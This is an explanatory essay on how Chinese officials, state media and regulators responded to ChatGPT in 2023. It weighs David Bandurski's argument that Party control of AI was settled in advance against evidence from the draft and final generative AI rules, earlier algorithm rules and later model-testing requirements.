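# David Bandurski on China's official response to ChatGPT

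## What did Chinese officials and state media say about ChatGPT in early 2023?

David Bandurski directs the China Media Project, which the online magazine ChinaFile describes as an independent research project on the Chinese media at home and abroad. He joined it in 2004 after a master's degree in journalism, according to *David Bandurski*, a profile on Lingua Sinica. In April 2023 he published a short essay on the project's website, "Bringing AI to the Party", about China's first draft rules for generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party had settled the question of political control over Chinese AI long before the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

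The essay names ChatGPT once, in its first sentence, and treats the draft rules as the Party's first serious political response to it. It doesn't cover the previous two months, when officials, editors and police were already reacting. Those reactions are relevant to the thesis because they should look like old habits applied to a new technology if the Party already had its answer, and like improvisation if ChatGPT caught it unprepared.

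Chinese officials discuss such matters as questions of ideological security, the Party's term for protecting its official beliefs and its authority over public values from rival ideas. The Party treats this as part of national security. Officials call the danger "value penetration", meaning the gradual spread of foreign, usually Western, political values through technology or culture. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that drafted and enforces the rules on generative AI, is largely responsible for guarding against it online.

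In a paper partially translated in Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, Zhou Ting and Pu Cheng of the Communication University of China wrote that nobody could audit ChatGPT's answers in advance, so seriously wrong ones would slip through among the mass of replies. A chatbot is harder to police than a newspaper because it composes a new answer to every question, whereas an editor can check an article before it runs and a censor can delete a post afterwards.

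### Closing the side doors

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China. It accepted no sign-ups from mainland or Hong Kong phone numbers, Time reported in February 2023, and told Reuters that "conditions in certain countries make it difficult or impossible" to operate there. (The company still did not allow access from China in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026).)

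People got in anyway by using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, borrowing a foreign friend's phone number, or buying a login on the shopping site Taobao. The easiest way was through WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Dozens of WeChat accounts had connected to ChatGPT through a programming interface, so their visitors needed neither a VPN nor a foreign number, Coco Feng explained in *ChatGPT ban* in the South China Morning Post. The Great Firewall, the state's filter on foreign websites, did not yet block ChatGPT itself, according to Freedom House's *Beijing’s impact on AI-generated content, COVID-19 deaths, Alibaba “golden shares”* (2023), so in February regulators were in practice targeting the intermediaries that provided access. By 11 April, the firewall did block ChatGPT, Gordon (2023) wrote in Fortune.

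The first chatbot to be suspended, however, was Chinese. ChatYuan, made by a company in Hangzhou, opened to the public on 3 February. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?* (2023) reports that on 9 February, six days later, ChatYuan posted a notice saying it had suspended service because of a violation of regulations. Taiwan News reports that the service lasted three days. Users had been sharing screenshots of its answers. One listed weak investment, a property bubble and pollution among China's economic troubles and concluded that there was no cause for optimism about the outlook. Another called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression.

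In one screenshot, ChatYuan praises Xi Jinping, China's leader, as "a great leader, a reformist". When China Digital Times, a site that tracks Chinese censorship, asked for a comment on Xi, the chatbot replied that the question contained forbidden terms. The developers had evidently installed a filter that did not cover the property market. Many users concluded that the chatbot was taken offline because of its answer about the economy. That is plausible, but the company declined to comment, and a later notice mentioned only system maintenance. If the users were right, a chatbot could break the rules with no American company involved.

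Freedom House noted that links to the ChatGPT workarounds reportedly stopped appearing in WeChat and Taobao searches around 10 February. The police then became involved after a notice spread in Hangzhou on 16 February that the city would lift its driving limits, which are based on number plates. A resident had made the notice with ChatGPT as a joke and shared it in chat groups. Irene Zhang (2023) observed in *China's ChatGPT Fever* that it fooled people because it imitated the style of local government so well.

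In the second half of the month, Beijing's police warned on their WeChat account that "villains" might use ChatGPT "to commit crimes and spread rumours", though they also called it "fun". Zhuang, in *Police in China warn against ChatGPT ‘rumours’ and scams*, describes this as one of the first comments on the chatbot from the security services. The post gave no examples of such rumours, but it cited unnamed research institutes that had found ChatGPT would answer conspiratorial questions persuasively and without sources. That sounds very like a finding by NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, which Zhou and Pu cite by name for the same point. The post offered public-order advice and did not touch on Western values.

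State media criticised ChatGPT on ideological grounds. On 20 February China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, posted on the social network Weibo that ChatGPT "could provide a helping hand to the US government" in spreading disinformation and manipulating global narratives. A companion post on Twitter, which ForkLog reproduced, cited an expert's claim that only a few articles can influence ChatGPT's output on specific questions. The accompanying video's main example was about Xinjiang, the western region where foreign governments and researchers accuse China of abusing Uyghurs and other minorities. Yeung and Chang's *Chinese apps remove ChatGPT as global AI race heats up* reports that ChatGPT described allegations of mass detention and forced labour when asked about Xinjiang. Beijing denies these allegations and says the camps were vocational training centres that have since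 closed.

The example is thin evidence that anyone in Washington arranged ChatGPT's answer. It shows only that the answer differed from the Chinese government's, as one would expect from a model trained mostly on text published outside China.

Not everything in the state press took this line. Three days earlier, China Daily had run *The rise of ChatGPT prompts call for AI regulation*, an opinion piece by an outside contributor (Tang, 2023). Tang worried about plagiarism, fake identities, privacy, legal liability and bias, and proposed watermarks for machine-written text. Little in the article was specific to China, and it carried a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily the paper's. Yeung and Chang quote China Daily as calling for "strict regulations", but the phrase appears in Tang's piece, so the newspaper's own position may have been less settled than the quotation suggests. The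 state-owned Securities Times, meanwhile, ran a front-page commentary about the risks of investing in AI companies.

On 22 February Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, either directly or through third parties. Its sources, unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, said companies would also have to report to regulators before launching similar chatbots of their own. Tencent had already suspended several services, whether they connected to ChatGPT or were copycats. Other outlets carried versions of the story, such as The Business Post's *Don’t offer ChatGPT services* (2023).

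Two executives at large technology companies, also unnamed, told Nikkei that none of this surprised them. One had understood from the beginning that ChatGPT "can never enter China due to issues with censorship". The other said they would have avoided it even without a ban, because some user was bound to ask a politically sensitive question and the authorities would hold the platform accountable for the answer. Such liability predates ChatGPT, and it leads companies to do much of the censoring themselves before the authorities issue any order. Of everything said in February, the executives' remarks fit Bandurski's thesis best.

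None of the reporting cited here points to a published order, although Time wrote of "explicit bans". Feng's checks on the same day found four WeChat services disabled. One displayed a notice about "violating relevant laws and regulations" without saying which. Two others had sent their users to replacement accounts, which were still working that afternoon. The operator of a surviving service said that regulators had asked them not to speak to the press. Yeung and Chang found other accounts that cited "relevant business changes" or "various reasons", and they called the cause unclear. By 24 February some of the Chinese reports about the ban had disappeared, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Stock Frenzy Cools Amid Reported Chatbot Ban* (2023). An unpublished instruction is the most likely explanation, given how many services went offline within a few days of each other, but the testimony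 for it remains anonymous.

The CAC used the phrase "value penetration" later, in an annual report on China's digital development released in late May. In *China's internet watchdog warns of 'serious challenge' to governance and regulation*, Feng reports that the agency warned generative AI could pose a "serious challenge" to governance, regulation and the labour market. It saw a threat of value penetration in the haphazard adoption of new technologies, including generative AI, quantum computing and Web3, a proposed decentralised successor to today's web. This assessment carries more weight than a newspaper's video because the CAC writes the rules, but it placed no duty on anyone. Of these statements, only the instruction to Tencent and Ant Group, if Nikkei's sources were right, required a company to act.

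### Whose values does a chatbot carry?

Chinese academics explained the fear of value penetration most fully. Their papers are opinion and don't commit the government to anything, but they include the reasoning that a one-line warning leaves out. *A Reshaped World?*, a study of ChatGPT and national security by scholars at Huaqiao University, contains the most careful version. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has translated it.

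The Huaqiao scholars see states as competing for power through technology, through institutions such as standard-setting bodies, and through discourse, or the ability to set the terms in which people talk about a subject. With ChatGPT, they argue, discursive power comes to depend on how the model is designed. Whoever can set the algorithms, and thereby influence what goes into the model and which outputs it tends to produce, "will hold discursive power".

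Their account of how OpenAI built ChatGPT shows that this influence could slant the model through both its training text and the rankings of its answers. The model first learned from an enormous body of text. OpenAI's engineers then supplied sample dialogues and used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, rankings of the model's answers train a second system, the reward model, which then pushes the chatbot towards the kind of answer that ranked well.

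The scholars claim that the international internet is full of stereotype and prejudice, and that developers lack the technical means and the money to remove it all. They also make a stronger claim, that a country with a dominant position in the world's network data could deliberately plant false material there so that models learn its way of thinking during training. They give no example of this. The biased answers they do mention, which played down the contributions of Black women and belittled certain politicians, have little to do with China.

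The scholars argue that such influence would be hard to notice, calling it "more subtle" than anything in earlier contests between states. They reason that people who talk to a chatbot reveal their habits of speech, current interests and perhaps identity. An operator could use many such conversations to profile a whole group, then choose the style of propaganda that the group already finds familiar and likeable. Older propaganda is fairly easy to recognise because everybody gets the same message, whereas this kind would reach each reader in a different form, as the answer to a question the reader had asked. The argument is coherent, but it rests on what a state could do with such a tool, not on any measured change in users' opinions.

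In the same paper, the scholars also worry that once ordinary people and private groups can produce convincing text and video, the state and the mainstream media will lose control over the production of credible news. Groups that master the technology will then compete with the state over "the right to interpret the truth". A Chinese chatbot could cause this problem as easily as an American one, so keeping American products out would not prevent it.

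Writers in the military press developed the argument about makers' values into a theory of weapons. Zhang translated several of their articles in *The PLA on Generative AI + NYC Meetup!* (2023). She says few members of the Chinese public read these publications, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses them for training and education. The articles are signed by individuals, so they show what officers and instructors were being encouraged to think about rather than official doctrine.

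On 4 April, Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan of the army's Academy of Military Sciences wrote in the PLA Daily about cognitive warfare, the attempt to win a conflict by changing how the other side's people and leaders perceive it. They said that developers control a chatbot's "cognitive stance" through the training data they hold, and pointed out that Chinese made up only 0.1% of ChatGPT's training text. They feared "standard answers" carrying American values. They also distrusted the free version, comparing it to the cheap or free software that, in their account, America had once used to make the world dependent on its operating systems.

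Other officers saw an opportunity. On 9 May, Wang Ligong and He Bing advised readers of the same newspaper to profile opponents with big data and send them material designed to change their attitudes to war. The Huaqiao scholars feared a similar technique from abroad.

The factual basis for these claims was often poor. Zhou and Pu, of the Communication University, repeated a story that ChatGPT had answered that the United States may shoot down a Chinese civilian balloon but China may not shoot down an American one. Pekingnology's translator tried the question and could not reproduce the answer. Wang Wenbo, writing for the army's social media brand, accused Reuters of releasing thirty deepfake videos during the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, but Reuters had identified them as fakes. A columnist from Henan province, quoted by Asia Times, compared ChatGPT to opium, "a chronic poison",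 but this was a private opinion and not evidence of policy.

The 0.1% figure is a better argument, up to a point. With so little Chinese in the training text, English-language sources were bound to dominate. But if OpenAI had fixed a political stance in advance, ChatGPT should have behaved similarly in every language, and a test that April found that it didn't. NewsGuard gave the default version of ChatGPT seven prompts that asked for news articles advancing well-known false stories about China. It declined six of the seven in English but was far more likely to write the articles in Chinese, Macrina Wang (2023) reported. This result fits the idea of a single American line much less well than the milder claim that a model reflects the text and tuning it received in a given language.

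On 12 April, China Daily published a video claiming that the United States ran a secret biological laboratory in Kazakhstan to study how viruses pass from camels to humans, with the aim of harming China. Macrina Wang (2023), in *Beijing Deploys ChatGPT to Advance 'Biolabs' Disinformation Narrative*, found no evidence for this claim. The video cited ChatGPT as an authority, showing someone ask it in Chinese with whom Kazakhstan had set up its Central Reference Laboratory. The chatbot replied that the US Department of Defense funded the laboratory.

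Even that reply did not fully support the claim, since funding a laboratory is different from running one. It was also out of date. Kazakhstan's foreign ministry had explained in 2020 that American money helped in the past, but Kazakhstan now owned the laboratory outright, paid for it alone, staffed it with its own specialists and developed no weapons there. Wang believed this was the first time Chinese state media had cited a chatbot as an authority on a subject in the news. Seven weeks earlier, the same newspaper had warned that ChatGPT might serve American disinformation.

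### Praise from the science ministry

Other parts of the government were enthusiastic throughout. On 13 February, a week before China Daily's warning, Beijing's city government published a white paper on AI that promised to support leading companies in building "large models comparable to ChatGPT". Zhang reports that the city also opened 15,880 public-sector datasets to AI firms for training.

On 24 February, two days after the Nikkei story, a Reuters journalist asked about ChatGPT at a government press conference. Chen Jiachang, head of the high-technology department at the Ministry of Science and Technology, answered that it already showed some features of general AI. The state broadcaster's report led with the ministry's support for the industry and quoted Chen as saying that the technology "has the potential to be applied in various industries and fields" (CGTN, 2023). The science minister,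 Wang Zhigang, went further, saying "We have to see that ChatGPT is doing very well", according to Bloomberg's *China Prepares to Police AI as ChatGPT Frenzy Spreads* (2023).

Accounts of the minister's caution differ slightly. Taipei Times (2023) reports him saying that, from an ethical standpoint, technologies like ChatGPT should not face too many limits, though every technology has "two sides". Pekingnology's longer translation has no such sentence, but in it the minister calls technology a double-edged sword and speaks of measures to make sure that it does no harm. On 5 March, at the annual session of the legislature, he again spoke admiringly, saying that chatbots all work on the same principles but perform differently, just as everyone can play football but few can play like Lionel Messi. *Minister calls for ethical AI development* (Zhang, 2023), China Daily's report of that day, says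 he urged Chinese scientists and companies to develop AI and to use it ethically.

Investors followed these signals closely. Shares in Beijing Deep Glint, an AI company, fell 5.5% on Thursday after news of the WeChat closures, then rose more than 3% on Friday, when the ministry spoke.

The science ministry's and regulators' statements are compatible, although there may have been a quarrel between ministries. The science ministry wanted China to have the technology, while the regulators objected to a version whose answers no Chinese authority could control. Chen's list of tasks for the ministry included a governance system to keep AI secure and controllable. Mark Natkin, a technology consultant in Beijing, suggested to Time that a chatbot developed in line with policy might help the government deliver its approved narratives more efficiently. The Huaqiao scholars' argument supports this view,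 since whoever sets a model's preferences holds the power, and in a Chinese model that could be the Party.

The minister said on 24 February that rules would take time and would "come after we understand the technology". The CAC published its draft measures less than seven weeks later, on 11 April.

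## How did Bandurski explain the Party's controls on AI?

Bandurski wrote "Bringing AI to the Party" the week the CAC published its draft measures on generative AI. By 18 April, Denton (2023) had posted it to a mailing list for scholars of Chinese literature and culture. Bandurski seems to have written nothing else about ChatGPT between December 2022 and mid-2023, so this essay is the only evidence of his view of it. The title plays on a remark by Zhang Xiaogang, a computer engineer in Australia, who said the rules amounted to making AI join the Party first and would stifle innovation.

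Bandurski spends one paragraph on the draft. AI output would have to reflect core socialist values, the official list of twelve that the Party set out in 2012, and could not subvert state power. Users and service providers would be responsible for the content, and providers would need a security assessment.

The full text is more demanding than this summary suggests. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated all twenty-one articles in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 5 makes a provider responsible "as the producer" for whatever its product generates, even through another company's app built on its programming interface. Before opening the service to the public, the provider must submit its security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithm with the state. If a forbidden answer gets through, the provider must filter it and, within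 three months, retrain the model to prevent it from recurring. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines run only from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), but regulators could also suspend or close the service, which companies would fear far more.

Bandurski is slightly imprecise about users. In the translation, the producer's responsibility falls on those who use generative AI to provide a service. Ordinary users, by contrast, must register under their real names, and the provider must cut them off if they use the product to break the law. This puts most of the work of policing a chatbot on the company that runs it.

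The list of forbidden content in Article 4, from separatism to anything that may upset "economic order", is a familiar kind of censorship, which withholds information. The rule that output must reflect core socialist values also goes further. It is closer to information guidance, which means steering opinion by shaping what people are told. Chinese newspaper editors have long worked under both censorship and guidance, and Bandurski begins his argument with these editors.

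### From newspapers to data

Bandurski's central claim is that "the political indoctrination of Chinese artificial intelligence was fait accompli" from the start. He traces this to a September 2004 Party decision on strengthening its "governing capacity", which included the phrase "Party control of the media" (党管媒体). Under this principle, the Party controls all media, whatever the technology.

The idea predates the phrase, and Bandurski connects it to the Maoist notion of "Party spirit" and to "correct public opinion guidance", a formula from the press restrictions that followed the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. In 2004 the Party faced a lively commercial press that sometimes tested the limits, and websites where ordinary people had begun to publish. The principle was therefore a response to new media, and the Party had already experienced something like the arrival of ChatGPT at least once.

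Bandurski then says that the principle developed with each change in technology. This is the least supported part of the essay, since his only illustration is a picture from a 2019 article on combining old and new media. Other documents support the claim better. China Media Project's *Innovation so the party can shine* (2016) recorded Xi's demand that all media, from newspapers to mobile platforms, "must be surnamed Party", as if they belonged to the family. Zhuang Rongwen, then the new head of the CAC, set out a programme for tighter control of social media in *China's New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online* (2018). The China Media Project reported that all seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, attended a session on digital media in January 2019, part of it at the People's Daily.

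Bandurski doesn't mention a further link, in the wording of the rules. *“党管传媒数据”巩固壮大主流思想舆论* (Zhang and Guo, 2024), a Chinese journal article on Party control of media data, quotes Xi as saying that Party control must reach every platform with the attributes of media and the capacity to mobilise public opinion. The quotation comes from a collection of documents published in 2018. The draft measures require a security assessment designed for services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". Official Chinese is full of stock phrases, so the resemblance does not prove that one text led to the other. Still, it connects the media principle to a specific duty on AI companies more directly than anything in Bandurski's essay.

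Bandurski next quotes two passages from the cultural development plan for 2021 to 2025. The general offices of the Party and the cabinet released the plan jointly on 16 August 2022, according to China Daily's *Guideline for cultural development during 2021-25 period unveiled* (2022). That was three and a half months before ChatGPT came out. One passage encourages cultural businesses to use AI, along with big data, 5G, cloud computing and blockchain, to modernise how they make and distribute their work. The other, which opens the plan's working principles, requires "the comprehensive leadership of the Party" and lists Party control of propaganda, ideology and the media.

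Bandurski concludes that the leadership saw AI as the future of Chinese culture and was counting on it, but on clear conditions. The two passages show that officials could promote AI and insist on political control in the same document without seeing a contradiction. They are much weaker evidence of how officials viewed AI in particular, because AI is one item in a list of technologies for publishers, film studios and printers, and the clause on Party leadership would apply equally to a printing works and a language model.

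The last document Bandurski cites is a July 2022 article by Huang Chuxin in the People's Tribune, a magazine of the People's Daily. Huang directed a research centre on digital media at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution. He argued that big data, AI and other new technologies were challenging Party control of the media "from the inside out", and that the Party should move to "Party-controlled data" (党管数据).

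Bandurski reads Huang's proposal as an attempt to rebuild an outdated idea of press control on a new understanding of how people, and perhaps machines, produce information. Huang was writing about journalism, but the proposal clearly applies to chatbots too. The Party can't control a program that composes its own text by supervising a newsroom, but it might by supervising the data the program learns from. Article 7 of the draft measures requires training data to be lawfully sourced, accurate, objective and diverse.

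But Huang's article is a scholar's proposal, and its appearance in a Party magazine does not make it policy. The idea was not new either. Zhang and Guo cite a 2018 article by Ye Zhenzhen with almost the same title as Huang's slogan. They warmly support the idea, calling data a resource for governing as important as the gun and the pen. Yet in early 2024 they still described Party control of media data as a new subject that lacked an overall design, common standards and trained people. They complained that media staff tended to think of data as the IT department's problem. If they are right, the essay's final line, "Welcome to the era of Party-controlled AI", was premature as a description of how Chinese institutions worked, though it may describe what those institutions intended.

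### Empowerment and restraint

Bandurski calls the pattern in the cultural plan "empowerment and restraint", and thinks it has governed Chinese media since the first cautious reforms of the late 1970s. The documents he quotes suggest something closer to a bargain than a cycle of loosening and tightening. Under this bargain, companies may develop a technology, and even receive help with it, as long as the Party keeps the final say over what reaches the public.

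In China, as elsewhere, "innovation" refers to new ideas, products and markets. Bandurski argues that Chinese leaders also use the word for new methods of governing and control, meant to preserve the Party's rule. Huang's proposal would count as innovation in this sense. So would a rule that makes a company retrain its model after a bad answer, since controlling newspapers and websites never required such a rule.

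This helps explain what Bandurski means when he says nothing fundamental will change. He expects generative AI to "bring surprises", and he adapts Deng Xiaoping's advice to cross the river by feeling the stones, meaning to proceed by trial and error. In his account, the Party keeps changing its methods to serve the same purpose.

Bandurski warns against assuming "that China's leaders are racing to catch up". He therefore treats control of AI as long-standing policy rather than a result of alarm at ChatGPT. He does not use the phrase "ideological security", and he does not discuss the February closures or the blocking of ChatGPT, so his essay does not establish why access ended.

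### The rules that came before ChatGPT

Bandurski says his case is "writ large in the history of the internet and data regulation in China", but the draft measures are the only regulation he discusses. This is odd, because two earlier sets of AI rules would support his case better than a cultural plan or a magazine article.

The first governs recommendation algorithms, which select what appears in a news or video feed. The second governs "deep synthesis", the official Chinese term for text, sound and images that software generates or alters. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) gives the dates when both were drafted and signed. The CAC's notices, *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022) and *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), give the adoption and publication dates.

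| Stage | Recommendation algorithms | Deep synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Public draft | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 |
| CAC adopts the rules | 16 November 2021 | 3 November 2022 |
| Signed | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 |
| Published | 4 January 2022 | 11 December 2022 |
| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 |

Both sets of rules were drawn up before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but it is slightly wrong to say that both were public by then. The CAC adopted the second set, the deep synthesis rules, four weeks before the release. They were signed five days before it and published eleven days after it. The January draft, which Creemers (2022) translated in *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions*, already invoked the core socialist values in its first article.

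The political demands in these texts are explicit. Recommendation services must "uphold mainstream value orientations". The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) require providers to follow "the correct political direction", review both what users type and what the system produces, and carry out security assessments of new products that could sway public opinion. The provisions expressly cover "question-and-answer dialogues", so China had signed political rules for chatbots before ChatGPT was released. They had been in force for a month when ChatYuan shut down over what Global Voices calls a breach of existing regulations, although it is not clear which regulation it had broken.

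This strongly supports Bandurski's main claim. It also makes the draft measures harder to explain, because a government that already had chatbot rules in force should not have needed new ones three months later.

### Routine or alarm?

China specialists disagreed about this at the time. Two of them came close to Bandurski's position, though neither mentions him, in Webster and Toner's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* (2023), a forum published during the consultation on the draft. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University called the new rules "unsurprising". He wrote that the CAC had gained primary authority over online content in 2014 and had since issued very similar regulations for every kind of online publishing. The prohibited content, the liability of large providers and the security requirements all resembled earlier rules. Seaton Huang of the Council on Foreign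 Relations, an American think tank, also saw no change in the draft's approach to censorship.

Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought that "major alarm bells" had rung among regulators and censors because Chinese censorship had relied heavily on spotting forbidden words in searches and messages. This would not work on a system that can express the same thought in countless ways. Companies would have to train their models to avoid sensitive subjects, and if they overdid it, the answers would become predictable and dull. The CAC had never supervised such work.

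Triolo cites no insider who says anyone was alarmed, but the technical argument is sound. Bandurski's history doesn't refute it, because a principle made for editors doesn't specify how to handle a language model.

Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in the same forum that the CAC had "rushed out new rules". The deep synthesis rules covered nearly the same applications, but regulators had written them out of worry about deepfakes, or realistic fake video and audio. A visible label makes sense on a fake video but does little about a chatbot's account of history. But Sheehan argued that the CAC could move fast because it had already built the tools. Regulators starting from nothing in February could hardly have published a draft in April, but this one could refer companies to the algorithm registry, a government database created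 under the recommendation rules, and to the labelling requirements for deep synthesis.

### Who shapes the rules?

Sheehan's July 2023 paper gives a different and fuller explanation than Bandurski's. It describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. A change in the world, such as a new technology, starts the process. Xi's views and Party ideology determine whether officials see a problem, and what kind. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies then argue over solutions, and the ministries write the rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers.

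The origin of the recommendation rules fits Bandurski's explanation. In 2017 the Party turned against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, because algorithms rather than editors were choosing what people read. But while the rules were being drafted, journalists and academics documented how delivery companies' algorithms pushed couriers into dangerous work, and the final text gained protections for workers. A 2021 campaign against big technology companies added limits on price discrimination. The draft had put the CAC alone in charge, but the final version shared the task with other authorities (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*). Companies could even influence the vocabulary, as Tencent did by popularising "deep synthesis" as a blander name for deepfakes.

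No one could have deduced any of this from the principle of 2004. Bandurski mentions only one Chinese scholar, Huang, who wants to extend Party control. The scholars Sheehan describes have other concerns, and some of their ideas become law. Nobody will consider a proposal that contradicts Xi's stated wishes, but Sheehan finds no sign that Xi directed the AI rules in detail. State media have not credited him with doing so, and the rules are not as uncompromising as policies he ran himself, such as zero-Covid.

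The two accounts disagree most directly over whether China was catching up. Sheehan writes that the spark for the draft measures "clearly derived" from ChatGPT's leap in performance, and that CAC officials judged their new deep synthesis rules insufficient and quickly began again. When the officials first met AI companies to discuss the algorithm filings, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies' staff resorted to metaphors. That sounds like people racing to catch up. But Bandurski's warning is about China's leaders, while Sheehan is describing the officials under them. The leaders may well have decided who should control AI while the regulators were hurrying to work out how.

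There is hardly any disagreement about the purpose of the rules. Sheehan ranks control of information first among the government's aims, ahead of AI's social effects and China's ambition to lead the industry. He writes that in the Party's eyes, "for a technology to be productive it first must be tamed", which is very close to "empowerment and restraint".

The other aims Sheehan described explain parts of the draft that Bandurski's history can't. Someone who knew only the principle of Party control could have guessed in 2022 that a Chinese chatbot would have to respect official values and that its maker would be held responsible for it, but not that the draft would forbid discrimination by race or sex, protect copyright in training data, or require every answer to be "true and accurate", which no language model could guarantee. The media principle is also a poor guide to AI that has little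 to do with publishing. Creemers pointed out that Baidu, the search company, was already planning to put its chatbot Ernie into cars and household goods, where few people would ask it about politics.

The principle also does not predict how strict a rule will be. After the draft came out, scholars and companies debated with unusual openness how to keep content controls without crushing a young industry. The Party's claim to control the media did not change over the next three months, but in a later note Sheehan describes the final Interim Measures, which the CAC issued that July, as "significantly less restrictive" than the draft.

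## Have events since 2023 borne out his argument?

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023, four months after Bandurski advised readers not to expect "any dramatic plot shifts". He was right about the politics. The table compares the measures with the draft that Huang and colleagues translated.

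| Subject | Draft measures, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Political values | Output must reflect core socialist values | Providers and users must uphold core socialist values |
| Liability | Provider answers for output "as the producer" | Essentially the same |
| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider takes "effective measures" to improve accuracy |
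| After a forbidden answer | Filter it and retrain the model within three months | Remove it, retrain with no deadline, and report to the authorities |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every provider, before launch | Services that could sway or mobilise the public |
| Users' real names | Provider must check them | No such clause |
| Penalties of its own | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or suspension | Warnings, orders to correct, or suspension |
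| AI that the public can't use | No express exemption | Exempt |

Most of the changes helped companies. *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, attributes the softer wording on accuracy to criticism of the draft. But some concessions were smaller than they look. *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that providers may still have to verify users under other rules.

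The exemption in the last row probably matters most to engineers. A laboratory may train and study a model that would fail every political test, as long as it doesn't offer the model to the public. The political restraint therefore applies mainly when a model is released.

The final list of forbidden content also drops the draft's clause on upsetting "economic order", but it includes "harming the nation's image". A chatbot whose answers about the property market were as pessimistic as ChatYuan's would be little safer under the new wording. Article 4 covers people who use generative AI as well as those who provide it, so Bandurski's remark that users would be responsible fits the final text better than the draft he was describing.

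Seven government bodies signed the Interim Measures, including the science ministry, whose minister had praised ChatGPT in February. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American research group, considers the CAC less prominent in the final version than in the draft. The regulators promise "equal emphasis on development and security" and shared public data for training, but they also ban inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. This combination is very close to what Bandurski called empowerment and restraint. He didn't predict in his history how far the regulators would retreat on accuracy and deadlines, but they retreated on very little that concerned the Party's authority.

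### Passing the test

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file the model with the CAC. According to *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the filing includes the company's guidelines for labelling and vetting training data, the hostile questions it used to test the model, and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that make the model cut an answer short. CAC staff reportedly then run extensive tests of their own. Bandurski is one of the four authors, so the report isn't independent support for his earlier essay, but it has far more detail on enforcement.

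The CAC doesn't publish its pass mark. The best public guide is a security standard from TC260, a technical committee under the CAC's authority. The standard lists 31 risks that a model's output must avoid, beginning with violations of core socialist values, and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It has applied formally since November 2025.

Colville and colleagues reproduce sample questions that the committee appears to have written. One, listed under separatism, asks how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan. Another, listed under ethnic hatred, is about exploring the margins of art to provoke reflection on morality. The only question about biological weapons asks how to accuse a country of developing them without evidence. Companies almost certainly run other safety tests, as Colville and colleagues acknowledge, but the samples suggest that the regulator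 is more worried about what people might read than about their building weapons.

These tests partly address Triolo's objection to keyword filters. The CAC has kept the keyword list but added checks on the training data and on how the model responds to questions. As Bandurski expected, it is using new methods for the same purpose as before.

Foreign chatbots remain largely out of reach for ordinary people in China. Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the CAC have other agencies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break Chinese rules, which gives the blocking of sites like ChatGPT a firmer legal basis. Companies, universities and research institutes have more freedom on paper, because the Measures don't apply to generative AI that they use without offering it to the public.

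Even with that exemption under the Interim Measures, a researcher in Shanghai could be unable to use ChatGPT, because OpenAI still refused access from China in June 2026. Someone using a VPN has to get past both China's restrictions and OpenAI's. Party control therefore explains only part of ChatGPT's absence, and nobody can tell how strictly Beijing would treat an American chatbot whose maker wanted to comply with its rules.

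### Three months behind

Bandurski's essay for the China Media Project quoted Zhang Xiaogang's warning about innovation and his prediction that Chinese AI would be "vested more and more with Party spirit". Bandurski didn't endorse the warning. He called the effect of political constraints on Chinese AI "an important and difficult question" and left it open.

By late 2026 Chinese companies were making some of the best models in the world. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, from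 the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

On another Artificial Analysis index, Kimi had done even better at its launch in October. It scored 55, against 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). It also cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5.

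The size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure deserves some weight because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. But even a ten-month lag is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry has been stifled.

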